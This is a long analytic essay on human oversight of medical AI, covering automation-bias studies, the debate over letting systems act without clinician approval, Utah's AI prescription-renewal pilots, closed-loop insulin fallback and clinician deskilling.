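A single doctor can miss a pattern of errors even if she is unprejudiced and has time to check each case. Suppose she sees ten patients a year from a group for whom the software is wrong three times in ten instead of once in ten. She might notice three errors where she expected one, and could put the difference down to chance. A hospital that pooled the results of 50 such doctors would see about 150 errors where it expected 50. Developers often don't provide the information that would prompt anyone to look for such a pattern. According to The Regulatory Review, developers disclosed the racial make-up of their data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

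Abulibdeh and colleagues draw partly on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people who contribute to an unjust structure share responsibility for changing it, even if none is individually to blame. They argue that current rules place responsibility on individuals and hide the part institutions play. Their article doesn't measure how often oversight is only symbolic, which probably varies a great deal between a rushed clinic and a specialist cancer meeting.

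Ben Green argued more generally in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often can't do the oversight that policies expect of them. In his view, such policies give a false sense of security, make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, and let vendors and agencies escape accountability for the harm it causes.

For example, a hospital committee might refuse a system that is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, but agree to it once somebody promises that a doctor will check every output. If the doctors catch only ten of the errors, the other 40 reach patients, and the hospital would never have used the system without that promise. Whether patients are worse off depends on how many mistakes the staff made before the system was introduced.

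Green wrote about government, and a doctor who can examine the patient is more likely to catch an error than an official who has only a file. But lawmakers have proposed the same remedy in healthcare. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* describes US state bills that would require a human to review an insurer's refusal to pay for care. *Keeping an Eye on AI* partly agrees with Green, warning that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

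### What the critics would put in its place

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve both before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

A hospital could gather part of this evidence through silent deployment, which *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) describes. The system runs on current patients without staff seeing its outputs, and the hospital compares those outputs with what happened. This measures how often the system is wrong but can't show whether clinicians would notice the errors. Their edits and overrides can show this once the system is in use. To find out beforehand, the hospital would need a simulation in which clinicians review test cases, some containing planted errors.

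Price, in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), writes that medical AI can be governed centrally (for example, by the FDA), locally by the hospital that uses it, and by the clinician in the room. He argues that too much of this governance falls to the clinician. As long as clinicians stay in the loop, he wants regulators and hospitals to give them clear, limited roles, with training and continued monitoring.

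*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) separates several such roles. A person may be there to correct errors, to keep things working when the system fails, to justify a decision, to protect the patient's dignity or to be accountable. These roles need different skills and different amounts of time. For example, a nurse who explains a cancer risk score kindly and clearly protects the patient's dignity without checking the score.

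In the long term, Price wants developers to prove that their systems can work with little or no help from clinicians. He wants the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI to evaluate systems as independent tools, including for use in places with little medical expertise. After a product reaches the market, experts would check random samples of its work. Developers could then no longer count on doctors to catch their systems' mistakes.

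Random checks would also find errors that nobody reports. Price notes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026) that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. Worse performance for one group of patients, for instance, doesn't fit the usual reporting channels, and a hospital that finds such a problem has no obvious way to tell others about it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* keeps the clinician as one layer of oversight and adds at least two more. Its example is software that checks head scans for bleeding in the brain. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the report for one patient. In the systemic layer, someone monitors results across many scans and has the developer retrain the software if its performance drifts. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces the regulations and the contract. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same error can report it to people with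 the authority to limit the software to certain patients or suspend it.

The researchers also provide a template for recording who does what, and they tried it in four fields, including automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In a hiring example, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the checking to the other. They didn't test whether hospitals that fill in the template have fewer errors.

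*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides the duties more simply. Developers define what the system is for, document its limits and validate updates. Hospitals handle purchasing, local testing, training, monitoring and incident response. Clinicians interpret the output for their patient. The reasoning is that a specialist performing an endoscopy can't inspect the training data, change an update or detect performance drift on her own, so she shouldn't be held responsible for them.

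Abulibdeh and colleagues propose more radical changes. They want teams to consider AI output alongside other opinions when discussing a patient, so that no reviewer has to approve or reject it alone. Community-owned bodies would have the authority to suspend harmful systems. Legal liability would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, so the endocrinologist could decide about the biopsy with less fear of being held liable.

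Most of these proposals need money and expertise. Price expects rich institutions such as Harvard or his own university to put the most effort into getting them right, and he wants standards that smaller hospitals can share.

### Errors in single cases

Defenders of the override reply, with good reason, that if a hospital removes it, nobody can stop an error in an individual patient's case. Real-time oversight is the only layer in *Keeping an Eye on AI* designed to change a single output before it does harm.

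The earlier example, in which 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, shows the limits of the other layers. A hospital that checks a random 60 of the 1,000 each month will find about three of the 50 errors, and if it checks afterwards, it will be too late for those patients. If the error rate doubled, the auditors would expect to find six, but they would also find six or more by chance in about 8% of months when the rate had not changed. A doctor who catches 30 of the 50 errors at the time protects 30 patients whom the audit would not have helped.

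The London case also supports the defenders. The false diagnosis got past the official reviewer, but a nurse who had not been appointed to oversee the software caught it the day after the invitation arrived. The man had come for a routine blood test, and with him in front of her, she questioned an entry in his record.

In a survey cited by *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for a specialist to oversee AI during an endoscopy. Participants in focus groups for *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2021) expected their clinicians to protect them from AI's mistakes. These findings are good evidence of what patients expect and a reason for hospitals to be honest about how much checking happens, but they can't show that the checking works.

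The reply is a weak objection to what most of the critics propose, because they don't want to abolish the override. Van de Sande and his co-authors want to make it usable, and the team discussions that Abulibdeh and colleagues propose would still include clinicians. The reply is a stronger objection to Price's long-term plan, since he wants systems that don't depend on constant supervision. He could answer that hospitals should have to show, for each use, that a clinician's checks prevent more errors than they introduce.

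The reply also assumes that a competent clinician is available. Price argues that a tool that does part of an ophthalmologist's job is no use to a town without one if it works only when an ophthalmologist double-checks its answers. Kabata and Thaldar, in *Human in the loop requirement and AI healthcare applications in low-resource settings*, examine the same conflict in rural and remote regions, where AI is meant to fill gaps in medical expertise. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that rules that assume a human is always available may add to the risk in poorer countries.

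Not everyone who works on AI in those countries agrees. Participants interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* regarded human validation as indispensable, partly because many models are trained on data from patients in rich countries and need review by someone who knows local patients. Both sides have a point, because the clinics with the fewest specialists may also be the ones where an imported system errs most often. Testing the system locally before deployment would help these clinics, since it needs specialists for a few weeks rather than for every patient.

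## The view that some systems should act without a clinician's approval

An automated insulin pump typically adjusts its dose every five minutes. Nobody could approve each change, least of all while the wearer is asleep. Some people want other systems to act alone too, mainly to save time or to reach patients who have no doctor nearby. Others go further and argue that requiring a doctor's approval makes a good system's decisions worse.

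### The case against required approval

The opinion piece *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026, argues that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, a doctor who corrects it will probably make the results worse. The piece names five tasks at which generative AI "rivals or outperforms" licensed doctors: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It predicts that AI will be ready to act alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

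The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla make this argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Both Khoslas could therefore profit if regulators accepted the argument.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the two main reasons proponents give for letting some systems act without a clinician's approval. People tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and this tendency is strongest among experts. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skill they would need to correct it.

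Emanuel also said in an interview with Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. This is an extreme case of the earlier point that a more accurate system is harder for a doctor to improve on. At 99.9%, even a doctor who catches every error adds more errors than she removes if she wrongly rejects more than about one correct recommendation in a thousand.

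The calculation is sound, but it assumes the 99.9% figure and treats all errors as equally harmful. It also doesn't account for what the doctor knows. The *JAMA* article compares medicine with chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and, by 2017, computers alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers. But both sides in chess see the whole board, while a doctor whose patient has just mentioned black stools has information that the software lacks.

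*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, raises the same question more tentatively. It starts from studies in which AI alone outperformed people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning. These results contradict the "fundamental theorem" of medical computing, that a person with a computer does better than either alone. But many participants had never used an advanced generative system, so training might close part of the gap.

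*Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* takes a middle position and proposes that hospitals keep adjusting how much a system may do alone, depending on the task, the risk and the results so far.

### How much of the evidence comes from real patients

Most of it doesn't, as the *JAMA* authors themselves acknowledge. According to Medical Economics, they rely on studies such as these:

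- In 159 simulated consultations, doctors acting as judges rated the history-taking of Google's AMIE system favourably 85% of the time, against 50% for human doctors.
- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine doctors managed 15.9% on a subset of 302.
- A Microsoft system found the right diagnosis in 56 difficult cases about four times as often as doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
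- Patients with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice assistant, against more than 56 days with standard care.

The insulin study was a randomised trial in real patients, but it had only 32. The oncologist Vinay Prasad lists "sixteen patients per arm" among his reasons for calling the *JAMA* piece "foundationally weak". The result may also reflect speed rather than judgement, because a program that can adjust a dose every day will usually reach the right dose sooner than a clinic that sees the patient every few weeks.

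The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that without evidence from real-world medicine the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that AI needs testing on real patients, and told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding AI back. The *BMJ Digital Health & AI* article also recommends studies in live clinics, because existing studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of medical practice.

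AI may perform a task well without helping patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial of decision support in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. The trial shows why a study that scores diagnoses can't settle whether AI should act without a clinician's approval. It doesn't refute the case for AI acting alone, because it tested AI as an aid to clinicians.

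The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion altogether. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that doctors have to stay in the loop and that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). That may be true, but it doesn't rebut the narrower claim that software could do the test better unsupervised. The same week, the FDA issued a discussion paper that considers assessing generative AI devices much as doctors are assessed.

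The *JAMA* argument is best read as the claim that requiring approval for a task may do harm if a system is reliably better than doctors at that task with real patients. Regulators would have to show that the system is better separately for each task, and for most tasks nobody has done so. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws lessons from Singapore, recommends considering more automation only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

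### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, before the patient notices anything. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that decides from photographs of the retina whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. No specialist reads the photographs first. Clinic staff take them, and the software recommends a referral or another test in a year, or reports that the photographs are too poor to use.

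In the trial behind the authorisation, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, the software detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and cleared about 91% of those without it. A specialist can reverse a wrong referral in one visit. The roughly 13% of patients with more than mild disease whom the software misses are worse off, because nobody has a reason to check them again after a negative result. Their doctor can still refer them if they report a change in their sight. Otherwise, their disease can be caught only if they come back for the next test.

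The clinic can also stop using the software altogether, and the FDA can restrict or withdraw the software's authorisation. This arrangement suits screening fairly well, because many patients would otherwise get no eye examination.

### Utah's prescription pilots

In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented Utah as the first state to evaluate "autonomous AI" for renewing prescriptions. The pilot covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the pilot aims to help patients who struggle to get renewals because doctors are scarce or expensive.

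The patient proves her identity, names the drug and answers questions about side effects and changes in her health. The system, made by Doctronic, then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or refers her to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve each of the system's renewals before it reached the pharmacy, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo. Utah plans to reduce this checking in stages. In October it also announced three new clinical pilots, including one with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes creams and gels for acne from photographs of the patient's face. Checking in that pilot will decrease in a similar way.

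| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | A doctor approves each renewal before it goes out | A doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out |
| Second phase | A doctor reviews renewals soon after the system issues them | A doctor reviews prescriptions for the next 400 patients weekly, after they go out |
| Third phase | Doctors check a random sample | A doctor checks at least 10% each month |

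The Doctronic column is based on the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), and the Nolla column on HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Doctronic's second phase differently, as a check on 10% of cases, which would mean no doctor looks at the other 90%.

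Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, doctors asked for more information on about 65 of the 720 recommended renewals, and thought the system had been too cautious in about 87 of the 280 cases where it declined to renew.

At least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, which is a more favorable figure. But the second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

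Agreement is also a weak measure of safety when the system and the doctor are missing the same information. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) objects that the system can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A doctor who reviews the same answers on a screen can't measure it either, so the two may agree and both be wrong.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, pointing out that a doctor was reviewing every decision. That is a fair defence of the first phase, but it hardly applies to the later phases, in which doctors do less reviewing.

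The state has since set up a joint working group with the board and, as HealthDay reports, dropped two drugs from the list. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit.

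Nolla must meet two conditions before each reduction in checking, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Its prescriptions must have matched the doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must have sent every patient for whom the drug was unsuitable straight to a doctor.

The second condition proves little if few of the patients are people who shouldn't have the drug. Suppose there are ten among the first 100. An app that misses one such patient in ten on average would still have a 35% chance of catching all ten (0.9^10). The state could make the test much harder by adding a few hundred invented patients with clear reasons not to take the drug.

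The law remains unsettled. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) explains that neither state nor federal law allows AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it wouldn't intervene. Holland & Knight note that, in the newer pilots, Utah has waived only its own enforcement. Federal law still applies, and neither the companies nor their doctors are protected from lawsuits.

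### The controls that remain

When nobody approves each output, the limits on what a system may do become more important, because they work even if nobody notices an error. A renewal system that can't change doses can't prescribe ten times the right amount, even if it misreads a record. It can still renew a drug that the patient should have stopped taking, because its limits allow renewals.

Referring uncertain cases to a doctor catches some of these errors. Doctronic's system must refer cases that are complex, fall outside the guidelines or contain conflicting information, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time. But a system can refer only the cases it flags as uncertain, so it doesn't refer those it gets wrong with high confidence.

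Referral also takes up doctors' time. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of online urgent care in which the AI's confidence was too low to give a recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the researchers had picked simple complaints. A company may be tempted to reduce such referrals. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more prescription renewals after doctors judged some refusals overcautious. Some of those refusals were probably needless, but a looser setting may also approve renewals that a doctor would have refused.

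Stopping a system protects patients only if staff have a safe fallback they can use straight away. If Utah switched off the renewal system, patients would have to go back to their doctors, but some of them joined because they couldn't get an appointment. A patient who runs out of an antidepressant can have withdrawal symptoms within days. A sensible fallback might let pharmacists supply a few weeks' tablets while clinics catch up.

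Suspending a system for all patients is the only one of these controls that addresses a fault affecting many people at once, and how much harm it prevents depends on how quickly someone finds the fault. Suppose a prescribing app issues 100 prescriptions a day and an update makes 2% of them wrong. If a doctor reviews all the prescriptions once a week, about 14 patients may receive a wrong one before the first review. If she instead checks 10% of them once a month, about 60 may. Her sample of 300 would contain about six of the errors, which is enough for her to notice the fault, but by then it would be too late to protect most of the patients.

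Someone must also have the authority to suspend the system. Utah requires monthly reports from Doctronic and can change or cancel the pilot. No single body has that role across the United States. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute, one researcher calls on Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight. Another argues that regulators review the model, but the risk to patients arises where it is deployed. For example, the accuracy of the retinal software depends partly on who takes the photographs.

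### Taking over from an insulin pump

A physiologic closed-loop device measures something in the body and adjusts treatment in response. The international standard IEC 60601-1-10, first published in 2007, sets requirements for developing the controllers in these devices, including a fallback mode for when automatic control can't continue. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises developers on designing and testing the devices. Both documents matter here because the person who takes over may not have been paying attention until the automation failed.

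Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes has a glucose sensor that fails at two in the morning. The pump must first detect the failure. Missing readings are easy to detect, but wrong ones are harder. If she lies on the sensor, the pressure can make it read falsely low, and the pump may withhold insulin she needs. A blocked tube is even harder to detect, because the pump may record insulin as delivered when none has reached her. The pump may have to infer the blockage from blood sugar that keeps rising despite larger doses.

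The pump must then warn her with an alarm loud enough to wake her and a message she can act on while half asleep. "Automatic dosing is off, background dose continues" is more useful than an error code. She would learn to ignore alarms if one sounded for every missed reading, so the pump should allow a short gap before sounding the alarm. During that gap, it switches to a fixed background dose that she and her clinic have already chosen.

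Next she needs to know the current state of her treatment, above all how much insulin from earlier doses is still working. Suppose a finger-prick test shows 12 millimoles of glucose per litre of blood, her target is 6, and one unit of insulin lowers the level by 2. She would need three units if no earlier insulin were still working. If two units are still working, she needs only one more. If the pump doesn't show those two units and she injects three, five units will be working. By this calculation her blood sugar would fall by 10, to 2, which is low enough to make her confused or unconscious.

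She can now dose manually, either by entering the amount in the pump or, if the tube is blocked, by injecting with a pen. She needs test strips, a pen and insulin that hasn't expired. She also needs to remember how to calculate a dose, and she may be out of practice after years of automatic dosing.

If she switches automatic dosing back on while her sugar is still high, the pump may give a second dose for the same problem, because it has no record of the insulin she injected with the pen. Before it resumes, the pump should prompt her to enter any recent injections and check that the new sensor's reading agrees with a finger-prick test.

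The sequence is similar in closed-loop anaesthesia, where a controller adjusts an anaesthetic according to the patient's brain activity. Here, an anaesthetist is already in the room and can respond in seconds. The patient can't report a problem, and stopping the drug completely could let her wake up during surgery. Briefly holding the last safe rate is therefore likely to be a better fallback than switching off.

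### Keeping the skill to take over

Clinicians need practice to take over from an automated system, and automation gives them fewer chances to get it. Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026), in *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, point out that automation can replace manual work with monitoring a machine. They want training to prepare clinicians to resume direct control, and they suggest setting the level of autonomy for each task rather than for a whole procedure.

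The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for detecting adenomas at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

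Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, however, and something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but couldn't rule out other differences, such as workload. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have repeatedly found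 that such software raises detection, which makes it more likely that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures, and the doctors may instead have searched less carefully once they were used to having help.

Manfredi and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 2026, still describe loss of skill as a concern rather than an established effect.

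The *JAMA* article treats the loss of skill as a reason to take doctors out of the loop, but that loss is also a reason to worry about what happens when the system fails. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. Regular sessions without the software are the obvious way to keep them in practice, but the Polish doctors were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies unaided when their detection rate fell. If the AI did cause the fall, occasional practice sessions are unlikely to prevent a similar one.

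## Can clinicians tell when the system is wrong?

Even a doctor who has kept her skills must notice that an output is wrong before she can override it, and the three views differ on how often doctors notice.

### Two rates that overall accuracy hides

Whether overrides reduce errors depends on how often clinicians reject wrong outputs and how often they keep correct ones. Neither rate means much alone, because a clinician could catch every wrong output by rejecting everything, or keep every correct one by accepting everything.

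Overall accuracy combines how often clinicians reject wrong outputs with how often they accept right ones. For example, suppose software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Dr Adams accepts every output and makes 100 wrong decisions. Dr Baker catches 60 of the errors but also rejects 60 of the 900 right outputs, so she makes 40 + 60 = 100 wrong decisions. Both doctors are right 90% of the time, so a hospital that compared only their accuracy would think them equally safe. But if a faulty update doubles the software's error rate, Adams will make 200 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases, while Baker will make about 133 if she keeps rejecting the same shares of wrong and right outputs.

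It also matters what the clinician would have decided alone, since a doctor who agrees with a wrong output may have already made the same mistake. To account for this, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded each physician's answer before and after the advice. They then looked at the cases in which the advice could make a difference, checking whether physicians who were wrong at first switched when the software was right, and whether those who were right at first kept their answer when the software was wrong.

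### Physicians who received wrong advice

Their study had 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant built on a large language model (software that generates text). CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The wrong answers were CORA's own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers.

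Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong at first and CORA was right, they switched in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). When they were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%), so they gave up a right answer about a third of the time.

When physicians judged that none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, because a physician who already half believes an answer may be more willing to think its sources support it.

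The 64.6% leaves out 44 cases in which CORA was wrong and the physician had also been wrong before seeing its answer. None of those cases ended with a right answer. CORA was wrong in 92 cases altogether, and the physicians caught 31 of those errors, or about one in three.

Chanda and colleagues compared each physician with herself, so they couldn't show how she would have done if all the advice had been right. A randomised trial can show this, and Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they compared physicians who received erroneous recommendations with physicians who received error-free ones. All had training in AI and were free to ignore the model. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite the trial in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* as part of their evidence that clinicians are susceptible to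 erroneous advice. If clinicians are susceptible, training doesn't remove the problem, though it may reduce it.

The concern is older than language models. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

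| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists rated most of the wrongly labelled images incorrectly. The design probably exaggerates the harm, because nobody read the images without a suggestion and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. Without unaided readings, part of each gap in accuracy between rightly and wrongly labelled images reflects the help that right suggestions gave.

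The 30% error rate is harder to interpret because it's far higher than a hospital would knowingly accept. Radiologists who see that many errors have more reason to be suspicious than those who see one a week. Clinicians using a more accurate system might therefore be worse at noticing its errors than these radiologists were.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, with 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them much more likely to decide accurately, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. According to the review, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and people defer more when an output is harder to check.

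### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

In 2024, staff at 16 primary care clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi could press a button in the patient's record during consultations to get advice from GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. They were free to ignore the advice. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who aren't physicians but can diagnose and prescribe on their own.

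In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians review 1,469 of these consultations and compare the notes before and after the advice. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and rated 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The clinician appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 cases and partly in 42, for a total of 67 (58%). Chen and colleagues and others cite this 58% figure.

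Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice, and put the uptake of beneficial advice at 22%. In 547 consultations, there were safety concerns about the clinicians' own first notes. The model's advice led them to remove the risk, at least partly, in 118 of these. In another 362, they left the risk in place although the model had given helpful guidance.

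That contrast is probably too strong. The researchers re-examined the 37 major cases and found that most involved omissions. In some, the model had endorsed a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Leaving the note unchanged counts as adopting such advice, whereas following helpful advice requires an edit. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all consultations, so inertia could explain part of the gap. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major cases. The study had no control group, and follow-up reviews found no patient whom the advice had harmed.

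The omissions are still serious because they resemble the 44 questions that both CORA and the physician got wrong. When software makes the same mistake as a clinician, she sees no disagreement. An override can't help in such cases, and the apparent second opinion may make her more confident.

Other errors were easy for local staff to spot. The model interpreted "FGC", the clinicians' shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Clinicians in a parallel study said that ill-fitting advice had lowered their confidence in the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues think this is one reason clinicians ignored so much good advice.

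*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same clinics. Experts reviewed 1,000 "red alerts", the high-severity warnings that the tool raised when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. They rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

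The experts considered only 284 of the 1,000 decisions clinically justified. Clinicians ignored the advice entirely in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from clinicians who followed some or all of it. The most common failure was probably to follow part of a sound recommendation and leave out something important. Recording only whether clinicians accepted or rejected the alert would have missed this.

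### Clinicians, AI and both together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, from medicine and many other fields, in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

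Newer clinical trials mostly fit this pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, half of the physicians with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who worked without it. Many of the physicians with GPT-4 evidently had better advice available than they used.

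*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes two further randomised trials. In Goh and colleagues' 2025 trial on managing patients' care, physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In Everett and colleagues' 2026 trial on diagnosis, physicians improved whether they saw the AI's opinion first or received it as a second opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial.

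| Trial or study | Together, compared with clinicians alone | Together, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024: written diagnostic cases | No clear difference (76% and 74%) | Worse |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025: written management cases | Better but slower | No clear advantage |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026: diagnosis | Better | No clear advantage |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2026: dermatology questions | Better (82.6% and 70.8%) | Worse (82.6% and 87.5%) |
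| Agweyu and colleagues, 2026: patients in Kenya | No clear difference in treatment failures | Not tested |

CORA alone was wrong in 92 of 736 cases, which gives its accuracy of 87.5%. The physicians caught 31 of these errors, but ended with a wrong answer in 67 cases in which CORA was right. In 61 of those 67 cases, they had kept their own wrong answer. They made 128 wrong decisions in all, 36 more than if they had accepted every answer from CORA. By the rule given earlier, their power to override CORA reduced accuracy, because the right answers they rejected outnumbered the errors they caught.

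This supports the case against required approval, but only for questions that come with all the relevant facts in writing. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks, not live consultations, so that evidence leaves out what a doctor can learn from the patient in front of her.

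Laboratory studies may also overstate how well clinicians spot the system's errors. Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025) warn in *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* that time pressure, distractions and institutional routines make clinics very different from controlled experiments. A physician who has an hour for six cases can read the model's reasoning, while patients in the Kenyan trial spent a median of 11 minutes with the clinician.

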